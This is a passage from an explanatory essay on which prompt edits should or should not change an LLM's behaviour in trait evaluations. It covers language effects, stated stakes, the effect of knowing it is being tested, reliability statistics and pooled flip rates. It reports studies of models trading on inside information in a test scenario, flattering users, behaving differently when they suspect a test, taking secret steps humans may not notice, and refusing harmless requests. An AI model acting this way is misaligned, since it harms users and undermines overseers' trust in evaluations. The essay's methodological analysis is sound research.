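For some traits, however, the definition depends on how the user behaves. Patience might mean that the model stays civil and helpful when a user is rude, which a tester can't measure with polite prompts alone. If the model gives full feedback on a hundred polite requests, but on only sixty of them when insults are added, the forty changed responses are evidence of impatience. A tester who had counted rudeness as a meaning-preserving change would instead report that the measurement of helpfulness was unstable.

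A patient model would ideally respond to the rude writers as it did to the polite ones, but rudeness is still relevant to patience, just as the user's opinion is relevant to sycophancy. The test of patience still has an invariance set, which might include swapping one insult for an equally offensive one.

If a developer allows a model to end abusive conversations, the tester also needs a directional test, which checks that sustained abuse makes the model more likely to leave. A missing "please" should make no difference, and neither should abusive words that someone else wrote. If a user pastes in an insulting email from her boss and asks how to answer it, the prompt contains the same words as an abusive one, but nobody is abusing the model. The tester therefore has to check who the abuse targets, which searching prompts for swear words can't show.

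### Language as instability or culture

The case for putting language in the invariance set is that people who write in Spanish should get the same facts, and the same degree of caution, as people who write in English. The case against is that a language carries information about its speakers and their surroundings, and a helpful answer may depend on both.

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave psychological measures to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 in English and Chinese. They ran each measure 100 times in each language, according to Dolan (2026) in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. The models' answers put more weight on relationships and context in Chinese, and more on individuals and formal logic in English. Lu, Song and Zhang interpret the differences between languages as cultural. The table shows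 why a tester shouldn't classify all of these differences together.

| Task | Difference in Chinese | Could the language be relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" | Answers were more group-minded | It depends on whose attitude the model is supposed to report |
| Explain why somebody behaved in a certain way | The situation got more of the credit or blame | Yes, if the language suggests where that person lives |
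| Judge whether "cigarettes are healthy" follows from "all things made of plants are healthy" and "cigarettes are made of plants" | The models more often rejected the argument | No, because an argument is valid or invalid in every language |
| Choose an advertising slogan for an insurance company | The models more often chose one about family | Yes, because the customers probably read the language of the request |

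MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives the two slogans from the last task, one promising peace of mind about "your future" and the other about "your family's future". A human consultant who received the request in Chinese might also assume Chinese-speaking customers and choose differently, which wouldn't make the consultant's judgment unstable. Assuming a different audience would not justify a different answer about the cigarette argument.

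Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute that there is a general tendency that needs explaining. They point out that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 items each. Running four items 100 times gives a precise estimate of how the model answers those four, but it doesn't show how the model would answer other items about the same trait. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. Prompt language had no significant overall effect in any experiment. It affected some models on some tasks, such as GPT-4.1 on two, but no model showed a consistent pattern.

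This seriously challenges the claim that language models in general have cultural tendencies, but it doesn't refute the original results. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang had to write new ones. They also used newer models and asked the models for reasons. In their experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. According to Dolan, Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made the answers to English prompts closely resemble those to Chinese prompts. The instruction could therefore have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for.

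The answer may also vary between models. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers with survey responses from the United States and China. Answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could resemble either country's responses, depending on the language and on whether the model was told to answer as someone from that country. Answers from GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models stayed close to the American responses even in Chinese.

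A difference between a model's answers in two languages can be described as either instability or culture. If a model is reliably more group-minded in Chinese, its attitudes are stable within each language but differ between them. Whether that is a fault depends on the trait being tested. A tester measuring the default assistant's own values would normally expect the same answer in both languages, but one measuring how well the model adapts to its audience might count the same answer as a failure.

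Calling a difference cultural is least helpful when the question is factual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* on research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus were more favourable to Beijing when answering in Chinese than in English. She also describes a *Nature* study that found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enters models' training data and can influence their answers about China. That may explain the difference, but it doesn't justify it in a test of honesty. If a model says in one language that an event happened and denies it in another, at least one of the answers is false.

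### Checking a translation

The tester has to know that the prompts mean the same thing before attributing a difference between languages to the model. A common check is back-translation. One translator puts the prompt into Spanish, a second translator who hasn't seen the original puts it back into English, and the tester compares the two English versions. This catches many obvious mistakes, such as a missing "not".

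Back-translation can miss a mistake that the second translation reverses. The Big Five Inventory contains the item "Is depressed, blue". A translator might use *azul*, the Spanish word for the colour, which doesn't mean sad. The second translator would turn it back into "blue", and the two English versions would match. The check also misses distinctions that English doesn't make. Spanish has a familiar "you" and a formal one, and both come back as "you", although the choice may matter in a test of agreeableness.

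Answer options need the same attention as questions. If the Spanish phrase for "strongly agree" sounds more emphatic than the English one, a model may choose it less often without having a different opinion. A reader fluent in both languages should compare the prompts directly, using the rule for the trait being tested, and check whether any difference between them calls for a different response.

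Translation can also distort how the tester scores the answers. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined whether image descriptions are analytic, focusing on individual objects, or holistic, paying more attention to context. It compared human-written English captions with professional Japanese translations of them. The balance between the two styles shifted by an average of 13.21% after translation. Both versions reflected the same people's view of the pictures, so the shift came from the language, the translation or the scoring method. A difference of that size between a model's own English and Japanese descriptions would therefore be little evidence that the model attended to different things.

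A tester can estimate how much of the difference between English and Spanish results comes from wording by commissioning two good Spanish translations of every prompt. Suppose the verdict differs between the two languages on 20% of the stories, and between the two Spanish versions on 15%. Most of the apparent effect of language could then come from differences in wording. If the Spanish versions differed on only 3%, the language itself would be a much more likely cause.

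### Answers that depend on the user's country

Some answers should differ even when the prompt is translated perfectly. Suppose a user asks "I'm 19. Can I buy alcohol?" In Japanese, the question probably comes from someone in Japan, where the minimum age is 20. In German, it probably comes from someone in a country where a 19-year-old can buy alcohol. In English, the country is less clear, and the answer is yes in Britain but no in the United States. The language helps show which law the user is asking about, so it is relevant to the answer.

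A prompt's language can hint at where the user lives, but this hint is irrelevant once the prompt names the country. "I'm 19 and live in Japan. Can I buy alcohol?" has the same correct answer in every language. To find out why a model's answers differ between two languages, a tester can ask the question in each, with and without the country. If the difference disappears when the prompt mentions Japan, the model was probably using the language to guess where the user lives. If it remains, the language is changing what the model says about Japanese law.

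*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) varied the prompt's language and the country it named separately in tests of six image generators, then scored the values expressed in the images, including power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). Changing the country from the United States to China raised the power-distance score by an average of 0.31 when the prompt was in English and 0.28 when it was in Chinese. Switching the language changed no score by more than 0.09 on average. If language and country had been changed together, the researchers could have mistaken an effect of country for an effect of language. The study tested only image generators, so it doesn't show that chatbots also respond more to country than to language.

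In tests of factual honesty and caution, a tester can put a checked translation in the invariance set if the prompt specifies every local fact the answer depends on, such as the country or the relevant law. If the prompt leaves out the country on purpose, the tester has to accept more than one good answer. "In Japan you have to be 20" and "In Germany you can" are both true, and a model that gives the first to a Japanese speaker and the second to a German speaker has not contradicted itself. Language is only weak evidence of location. A Japanese student in Berlin may ask in Japanese, so the model should ideally name the country it is assuming or ask where the user lives.

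## Stated stakes and hypothetical framing

Edits can also change what seems to depend on the answer. In the test with the hundred weak stories, the writer might say that she will quit her job if the story is ready, promise the model a $200 tip for a correct verdict, or explain that the story is only an exercise. The first remark concerns harm to somebody in the situation, the second a reward for the model, and the third whether the situation is real, though testers often call all three "stakes".

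| Edit | Factual honesty | Caution | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consequences in the scenario:** "I'll quit my job if it's ready" | Irrelevant: the story is as good or bad as before | Relevant: a mistake could do more harm | Relevant if it shows which verdict she hopes for |
| **Reward or threat to the model:** "I'll tip you $200 for a correct verdict" | Irrelevant: a tip changes no fact | Usually irrelevant: a tip puts nobody in more danger | Irrelevant, unless the tip depends on a pleasing verdict |
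| **Sign that nothing real depends on the answer:** "This is only an exercise" | Irrelevant: the story is the same | Disputed | Relevant if it removes the writer whose opinion the model might follow |

Whether hypothetical framing changes a prompt's meaning depends on how the harm would come about. A recipe for poison works just as well if the request for it began with "hypothetically", so that word shouldn't make a model less careful. But deleting files from a practice copy of a database does no damage, so a model that can confirm it is working on a copy has good reason to be less careful.

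### Thirty-six versions of an insider-trading scenario

Scheurer and colleagues (2024) published a scenario in which a language model trades shares for a company close to bankruptcy. A coworker passes on confidential news of a merger, and the model has to decide whether to trade on it, which would be illegal. The researchers found that how often the model broke the law depended on circumstances such as the pressure to perform and the risk of getting caught.

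Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, tested whether rewording a prompt without changing the dilemma would have the same effect. They compared the original with 36 formulations that they judged to preserve the core dilemma. Some changed a name, the punctuation or the structure of a sentence, and others rewrote the whole scenario. Each was run 300 times on seven models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B almost never broke the law. For Llama 3.3 70B, the highest and lowest violation rates were 88.7 percentage points apart. The gap was at least 70 points for DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, and Qwen3 235B was also volatile.

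The gap between the highest and lowest rates overstates the typical effect of wording, and it tends to grow with the number of formulations. Even if wording made no difference, 37 rates based on 300 runs each could easily span about 12 points by chance. The gaps here are far too large for chance alone to explain.

It is less clear that every formulation kept the stakes the same. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, the longer account of the study, shows an excerpt from the original next to one of the full rewrites.

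| Detail | Original | Rewrite | Possible effect on the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the shares so far | 7% | 8% | Slightly more pressure to act |
| Source of the tip | "a reliable source" | "a contact" | The tip is less certain |
| News | A surprise merger is coming | A major acquisition tomorrow | The decision is more urgent |
| Expected gain | The stock "will skyrocket" | It "should jump significantly" | The gain is smaller and less certain |

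Whether these differences matter depends on the rule. If the trait is refusing to trade on inside information, whatever the profit, all four are irrelevant and a model that changes its decision has failed. If the trait is weighing profit against risk, all four are relevant, although such small differences could hardly justify going from almost never breaking the law to usually breaking it. Henselmans and Prinzhorn seem to be thinking partly of the second kind of trait, since they allowed small numerical changes on the grounds that these don't affect the "central weigh-off".

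Changes to the company name are better evidence because they don't alter the profit, the pressure or the chance of discovery. Llama broke the law in 43.0% of runs when it worked for Meridian Partners, 53.0% for Granite Capital, 77.3% for WhiteStone Inc (the original name) and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. It is hard to think of a good reason for a company's name to affect whether the model obeys the law.

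The perfect record of Claude and the GPT models is harder to interpret, because a model that never traded would have the same record. To rule this out, a tester could make the merger public knowledge, so that buying the shares is legal, and check whether the model becomes more willing to buy.

### When a shorter prompt leaves out the pressure

On average, the four volatile models broke the law more often on the original prompt than on the variants. The Aithos Foundation followed up its study with *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, which tested 200 new variants of different lengths. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt but in only 1% with shorter variants. Qwen 3's rate rose from zero on much shorter variants to about 30% on slightly shorter ones. The researchers suggest that newer models may have seen the published scenario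 in training and learned to imitate the misconduct in it.

Another explanation is that much shorter variants may lower the stakes, since the scenario's length comes largely from details that put the model under pressure. If the short variants mention the looming bankruptcy only in passing, or leave out the colleague's encouragement, a lower violation rate could be a reasonable response. Variants of about the original length also had high rates, which fits both explanations. However, some older models, including Claude Haiku 3, broke the law less often on much longer variants too, and missing details can't easily explain that.

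A tester could separate the two explanations by listing every fact that bears on the decision and including all of them in every variant. If the published wording still produced more violations than new wordings with the same facts and length, imitation would be a much more plausible explanation.

### Tips and penalties

Promising a model money is a cleaner edit because the promise can be added without changing the task. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model did each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Promising payment for correct answers had no detectable effect on accuracy.

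The addition tasks couldn't have shown an improvement, because the models already got every one right without the promise. But the models solved only 25% of the Sudokus and counted the zeros in a table correctly only 27% of the time, so those scores could have improved. The result is good evidence that promised money does little to improve accuracy on such tasks. It doesn't rule out that a tip could lead a model to give a false answer, because Belotti and colleagues rewarded only correct ones. To test honesty, a tester should also promise the tip for a particular verdict, such as saying that a weak story is ready.

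Rewards can affect other traits more. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, told five older models that a task would earn them $1,000, or that failure would bring a loss or a punishment. The models then reported more motivation. Given two tasks, they were more likely to choose one that came with money or a threat of punishment. The effects on the quality of their work were mixed. A promised reward is therefore a relevant edit in a test of which tasks a model chooses, and if a model ignored it, the tester would have little reason to attribute motivation to that model.

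Nahum and colleagues also found that discouraging messages reliably made the models' work worse. One message ended with the claim that "there is no point in trying hard". A model that writes a shorter answer after reading this may be following the message, so the result isn't clear evidence that its motivation fell.

A similar problem affects an experiment in *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), which offered GPT-OSS-20B praise either for hedging when uncertain or for answering confidently. The model hedged in three or four of 24 runs when offered praise for hedging and in one of 24 when offered praise for confidence. These counts are small, and offering praise for hedging is close to telling the model to hedge.

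A penalty for wrong answers is a threat to the model, but it also contains information about the cost of a mistake. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, used such penalties in what amounts to a directional test of caution. They told 11 models that a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) points if it answers. This is better than 0 only if

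p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, but with a penalty of 100 points, only when it is more than 99% confident. Raising the penalty hardly changed the models' behavior. They typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

This is a clear failure, because a model that judged its own confidence correctly and followed the scoring rule could not be wrong so often under the highest penalty. The flat rate doesn't show whether the models ignored the penalty or were overconfident in their wrong answers.

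An experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. Researchers gave Gemma 3 27B an explicit confidence threshold for answering, and it declined more often as the threshold rose. Following a stated threshold may be easier for a model than working one out from a penalty, but the comparison is only suggestive because the model and task are different.

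Models can also react to the form of a threat or warning instead of the stated consequences. In preliminary experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found in seven cases that agents were more likely to hold back when a legal risk was presented as an explicit warning than when the same risk was stated as a plain fact. Testers measuring caution should therefore vary the amount of harm separately from how alarming the wording is.

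### Seven prompts and a hypothetical frame

In 2026, a team on ARENA, an AI safety training programme, spent five days testing whether rephrasing prompts changes the results of safety evaluations. They gave 14 models three evaluations, of honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini produced 26 variations of the prompts, from typing errors and formatting to changes in sentiment and framing. The team expected rephrasing to affect larger models less, and deeper changes to have larger effects.

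The results supported neither expectation. Most effects varied across models and evaluations. The main exception was that models were more sycophantic when the prompt was hypothetical. The effect was smaller in more capable models, although the team note that a few weak Llama models seem to account for much of this trend.

The study uses only seven base prompts: two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. The team ran each variation four times, so a model's sycophancy score for one variation comes from only 12 answers. They ran the original prompts 20 times, which gives a better estimate of sampling noise but doesn't make up for the small number of prompts. Many scores were already close to zero or one, so an edit could move them little further in that direction.

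The team also had many chances to find an exception. With 26 variations and three evaluations, they could make up to 78 comparisons, of which about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They acknowledge the risk of picking out one result. They had chosen their categories by hand and ranked them by how much they expected each to matter. In hindsight, they thought the selection had been too narrow and arbitrary, and suggested looking for categories in existing datasets instead.

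They called all 26 variations meaning-preserving, which is doubtful for the hypothetical ones. Changing "I think my story is ready" to "Suppose I thought my story was ready" removes the user's stated opinion, which should make a sycophantic model agree less, not more. The increase could mean that the models treated the hypothetical as a game and played along, and that the model judging their answers scored this as flattery. Reading the answers would help settle this.

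Results for harmful requests are similarly uneven. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave one small model 2,587 pairs of requests that were identical except that one was framed as real and the other as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% under the hypothetical frame, but compliance hardly changed, at 11.2% and 11.4%, because most of the requests no longer refused got ambiguous answers instead. Counting only refusals would therefore have shown a larger loss of caution than counting harmful answers. In a wider test of 35 models, calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points but barely changed the average.

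### Framing or part of the trait?

Researchers sometimes treat a feature of a scenario as a distraction when it may be part of what they want to measure. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. They gave 76 scenarios to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at successive points in its later training, and GPT-4o judged whether each response showed such behaviour. The rate rose from 25.0% in the earliest version to 46.1% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the finished model.

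To check whether framing could explain the pattern, Alparslan and colleagues labelled each scenario by hand. They marked 41 as having harmful wording, 37 as serving a social good and 44 as presenting humans as an obstacle. On average, these three features and their combinations explained only 15% of the variation in scores within each version of the model.

Even 15% may overstate the features' influence. The analysis used seven terms for the features and their combinations. If the researchers fitted each version of the model separately, seven random terms would explain about 9% of the variation among the 76 scenarios. However, their printed formula also gives every scenario its own constant, which could absorb the effect of any label that never changes, so it is unclear exactly what the 15% measures.

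Every version of the model received the same scenarios, so the mix of framings can't have caused the main trend, the fall. The finished model could still have become less responsive to one kind of framing. The judging is also a concern, because a second model agreed with GPT-4o only 69% of the time on average and 55% at the peak.

Harmful wording can reasonably be treated as a distraction. One scenario asks the model to handle climate sceptics who may disrupt a conference, and to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice". GPT-4o's instructions defined instrumental convergence as pursuing goals that nobody explicitly requested. This scenario explicitly requests secret steps, so a model that suggests them may be showing obedience more than a drive of its own.

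The opposite case is strongest for prompts that present humans as obstacles. According to the theory, an agent deceives or resists people because they stand between it and its goal, so even an agent with this disposition has no reason to act on it when nobody is in the way. The presence of an obstacle therefore belongs in the rule, and adding one should raise the score. Statistically removing its effect would remove part of the trait. Alparslan and colleagues also describe their label for harmful wording as a rough indicator of how goal-directed the prompt is. The theory is about goal-directed agents, so treating harmful wording as a distraction is doubtful too.

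Whether a change in the goal's social benefit preserves meaning depends on what is being tested. If the theory is that almost any goal leads to the same means, it shouldn't matter whether the goal is better schools or more paper clips. But the benefit is relevant if a researcher wants to know whether a model treats good ends as justifying deception.

The labels can't settle these questions because they compare different scenarios. Matched pairs that change only one feature would be more informative. A tester could keep the conference and remove the sceptics, or keep the sceptics and remove the invitation to act secretly.

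### Signs of a test

A model may also change its behaviour because it takes the situation to be a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, found that four openly available models refused harmful requests 13.8 percentage points more often when told that the conversation was a formal safety test. Telling them that the company logged their answers to improve its product raised refusals by only 2.5 points, so the effect doesn't come from monitoring alone. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 3.9 points.

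Announcing a safety test may also hint that the tester wants more refusals, so these figures don't show how often models change their behaviour after working out for themselves that they are being tested. Garg and colleagues cite two studies that found smaller effects. In one, only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% between the two situations.

Telling a model that a situation is real doesn't provide a clean comparison either. In the 35-model experiment by Nayan and colleagues, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% with no label, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and 12.2% when it called the situation real. Both labels lowered compliance, perhaps by making the request sound serious. The models also may not have believed that the situation was real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were serving real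 users still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being evaluated.

These studies leave the size of the effect uncertain, but even a rare effect matters because of what a test is for. Let B(x, test) be the model's behaviour on prompt x when it thinks it is in a test, and B(x, use) its behaviour when it thinks a real user needs the answer. If all the prompts look like test material, a tester who tries a hundred edits learns whether

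B(e(x), test) = B(x, test)

for each edit e. A claim about how the model treats its users also requires

B(x, test) = B(x, use)

Consistent answers across any number of test prompt variations cannot establish that a model will behave the same way in ordinary use. A model could call all hundred weak stories "not ready" under every layout, translation and level of politeness, then flatter the writers who use it at home. Its flip rate in the test would be zero, but it would fail the one invariance requirement that connects the test to ordinary use.

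This holds even if the model has a good reason for the difference. An agent that deletes files freely on a practice system and carefully on a live one may be appropriately cautious, but the tester still can't use its behaviour on the practice system to predict what it will do on the live one.

A more useful comparison starts with real users' messages, used with their permission and without personal details. The tester can run each message unchanged, then again with features typical of a test, such as lettered options or a tidy invented scenario, and check whether the verdicts change. A change could mean that the model reacted to the signs of a test or only to the format, and the tester still has to find out which. If the verdicts stay the same, the model may have recognised both versions as tests, so the tester should also compare the results with a sample of the answers that users received.

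## How a wrong classification changes the trait score

Suppose a tester sends models A and B the same 100 requests for advice, first with little harm at stake and then with serious harm. A declines 20 requests at low stakes, and the same 20 plus 60 more at high stakes. B declines the same 50 both times. Neither model's decisions change when the tester rewords the requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
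|---|---|---|
| Declines at low stakes | 20% | 50% |
| Declines at high stakes | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Flip rate when the stakes change | 60% | 0% |
| Verdict if stakes are irrelevant | Unstable | Stable |
| Verdict if stakes are relevant | Consistently more cautious when more is at stake | Insensitive to stakes |

The only difference between the models shows up in their flip rates, not in their averages. To know which flip rate is better, the tester needs a rule for which edits are relevant to caution. The tester can misapply this rule by putting a relevant edit in the invariance set or by leaving an irrelevant one out.

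### Counting a relevant edit as irrelevant

Suppose caution means declining more requests as the potential harm gets worse. Model A does this, while model B declines the same share of requests whatever the stakes. A tester who treats changes in stakes as meaning-preserving will fail A and give B a perfect score. A's behaviour looks erratic only because the score ignores the stakes, which predict how many requests A will decline.

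Psychologists argued about a similar problem for decades. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe how researchers averaged a person's behaviour over many situations and treated the differences between situations as error. Mischel, Shoda and their colleagues tested this assumption at a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. They observed each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behaviour in five situations, such as being teased by another child or praised by an adult. They then adjusted for how children at the camp typically behaved in each situation.

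One child was unusually aggressive in speech when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Another was most aggressive when other children were friendly. The average correlation between children's patterns in two sets of observations was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. It would have been zero if the patterns were only noise. These modest correlations leave room for plenty of noise, but averaging over situations would also have discarded a real difference between the children.

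A wrong classification can also give a model credit for ignoring changes it should respond to. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) guards against this by requiring two conditions for the absence of sycophancy. A model is pressure-independent if its answers stay the same when an authority figure asserts an opinion, and evidence-responsive if they change when the evidence in the prompt changes. A model that ignores everything except the question meets the first condition but fails the second.

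An experiment in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) shows how large this problem can be. Researchers took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and added the right answer to the prompt as a tentative suggestion from the user. Models they had trained on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted the correction only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. Because every suggestion was correct, a model that always agreed would have scored 100%. The acceptance rate is therefore informative only alongside the rate at which the same model accepts wrong suggestions.

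*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measured how often models gave in to unsupported pressure and how often they revised an answer after real evidence. Methods that reduced the first often reduced the second too, even when the researchers trained models to resist pressure and respond to evidence at the same time. A tester who measured only resistance to pressure would have reported an improvement.

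A challenge that contains no evidence, such as "Are you sure?", is harder to classify. Suppose a model changes 20 answers after the challenge, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. A tester who counts only the changes from right to wrong will report ten failures and miss ten improvements. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both and finds that the balance between them depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers. Its results suggest that even an uninformative challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it has room to reason. The challenge shouldn't change a correct answer, but the tester can't treat every change as sycophancy.

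The mistake has further consequences if a developer trains a model to pass the test. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that pairs a plain question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?". The method uses the model's own reply to the plain question as the training target for both. Here, the user's preference was no reason to change the answer. But using the same method on pairs that differ in stakes would train model A to behave more like model B.

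### Counting an irrelevant edit as relevant

The opposite mistake can make an effect of wording look like a trait. Suppose a third model, C, declines 80 of the 100 requests when the prompts contain the word "urgent" and 20 when they don't, regardless of how serious the harm is. If the tester's high-stakes prompts all contain "urgent" and the low-stakes prompts don't, C will get the same scores as A.

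| Prompt | Model A declines | Model C declines |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, without "urgent" | 20% | 20% |
| Minor harm, with "urgent" | 20% | 80% |
| Serious harm, without "urgent" | 80% | 20% |
| Serious harm, with "urgent" | 80% | 80% |

The middle rows show that only model A becomes more cautious when more is at stake. A tester who compares only the top and bottom rows will wrongly conclude that both models do.

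A tester can also use this mistake to defend a claim after seeing the results. Suppose a model calls 90 of the 100 weak stories "not ready" when that option comes first, but only 40 when it comes second. The tester could argue that the order hints at the answer the writer expects, so the model was responding to context. Changing the option order would then count as a relevant edit, and none of the changed verdicts would count against the model's honesty. But under the rule for honesty, the verdict should depend only on the quality of the story, so even a real hint about the writer's expectations would not justify a different verdict.

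If testers can add any conditions they like to a trait, they can describe any set of answers as a trait. The model in this example becomes "honest when 'not ready' comes first". GPT-4o, whose answers to the trolley problem depended on whether the prompt described the scenario, becomes "utilitarian when the scenario is described". These descriptions may predict what the models do, but they no longer support the original claims about honesty or moral views.

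A repeatable pattern in a model's responses does not by itself make an edit relevant to the trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) points out that responses can be systematic without coming from a trait, because the model may be responding to the answer format instead of the question's content. A tester who mistakes this pattern for a trait will get the same result every time and may take that as confirmation.

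### One set of scores, two reliability coefficients

Misclassifying an edit also changes the reliability coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that testers often report with a score. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the differences a tester wants to measure. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981), which covers a branch of the statistics of testing, explains that the coefficient may change when a tester changes the range of conditions a claim covers, such as which test forms, occasions or examiners count as interchangeable.

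Suppose a tester gives many models the same single prompt and compares their caution scores. The tester knows from an earlier study how much of the variance in scores comes from each source.

| Source of the differences between models | Variance |
|---|---|
| Some models are more cautious than others on average, across all versions of the prompt | 4 |
| The edit affects some models differently from others | 6 |
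| Everything else, including sampling noise | 2 |
| Total | 12 |

If the claim is meant to hold across the edit, only the first source reflects what the tester wants to measure:

reliability = 4 / (4 + 6 + 2) = 0.33

If the tester confines the claim to the one version of the prompt that the models received, the second source counts too, because it is part of how the models differ under that version:

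reliability = (4 + 6) / (4 + 6 + 2) = 0.83

The scores are the same in both calculations. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the same step for essay marking. When researchers limit a claim to one fixed essay prompt, differences in how writers respond to prompts count as part of the quantity being measured instead of as error, and the coefficient rises.

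If the single prompt had high stakes, the higher figure of 0.83 would therefore mean only that the test reliably distinguishes the models' caution at high stakes. It would not show that the models that are more cautious at high stakes are also more cautious at low stakes. In the extreme case of models A and B, the averages are equal, but A reliably looks more cautious at high stakes and B does at low stakes.

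If the edit changes the option order, which is irrelevant to caution, a tester who wrongly treats it as relevant may report 0.83. That score makes the test look much better than it is, because the comparison between models may change when the order does. If the edit changes the stakes, a tester who wrongly treats it as irrelevant will report 0.33 and may conclude that the test measures caution badly, although much of the supposed error is a real difference in how the models respond to danger.

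The narrowest claim comes from repeating exactly the same measurement. In a pilot described in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a language model judge scored 20 responses twice with the same instructions. Its scores didn't change, so the coefficient was a perfect 1.000. According to the paper, this would be true however good or bad the judge was. The coefficient shows only that the judge repeats its scores when the instructions stay the same.

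The gap can be even larger in real data than in the invented example. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used five prompt formats to ask models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and losing their memory between conversations. One format asked the model to choose between two outcomes, another asked how much of one it would trade for the other, and a third asked it to predict its own choice. Five of the eight models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. For a claim about all formats of this kind, the reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348, even after averaging over the five formats. Hung's figures imply that a study with only one format would have a reliability of about 0.10 for that broad claim, but about 0.78 for a claim about that format alone.

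The low figures depend on treating the formats as interchangeable, which a researcher could dispute. Predicting a choice is different from making one, and a model might predict badly while having settled preferences. If so, part of what Hung counts as disagreement between measures of one trait is a difference between two traits. But a researcher who argues this has to give up the broad claim about the model's preferences and say which format measures them.

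### What a pooled flip rate hides

A tester can hide a doubtful classification by averaging the flip rates for several edits. In the study of Reddit dilemmas, three surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average, and two viewpoint edits flipped 24.3%. Pooling the five gives

(3 × 7.5% + 2 × 24.3%) / 5 = 14.2%

This figure does not give the flip rate for either kind of edit, and it depends on how many of each kind the tester included. Adding three surface edits with the same flip rate as the existing ones would lower it to 11.7% without making the models any steadier. A tester who wants a low flip rate can therefore get one by adding trivial edits.

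van Nuenen and Sachdeva report a pooled rate of 12.4% for all eleven of their edits. This total includes the six persuasion edits, so it combines changes that they would count as faults with changes that may be sensible responses to new information.

Averaging over models can hide as much as averaging over edits. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models alone and inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for instance by dividing a task among several calls to the model. On one set of sycophancy questions, a scaffold that divided each task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change for these two models is an increase of one point.

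This scaffold often removed the answer options, so individual calls had to answer an open question instead of a multiple-choice one, even though a scaffold may seem to leave the question unchanged. In a check of 150 tasks, 75 included the options before the scaffold divided them, but each separate call received the options in at most five tasks. Large changes in opposite directions are a good reason to check what the models received.

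Pooled scores are still useful when the claim is about an average. Shavelson and Webb give the example of teachers observed in reading and mathematics lessons. Averaging the two may distort a study of how teachers behave, because teaching differs between the subjects, but a headteacher may want the average as a measure of a teacher's general behaviour. Shavelson and Webb suggest reporting the results both separately and together so that readers can choose. For a disputed edit, a report would show the scores with and without the edit next to any combined score.

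### Signs that an edit is on the wrong list

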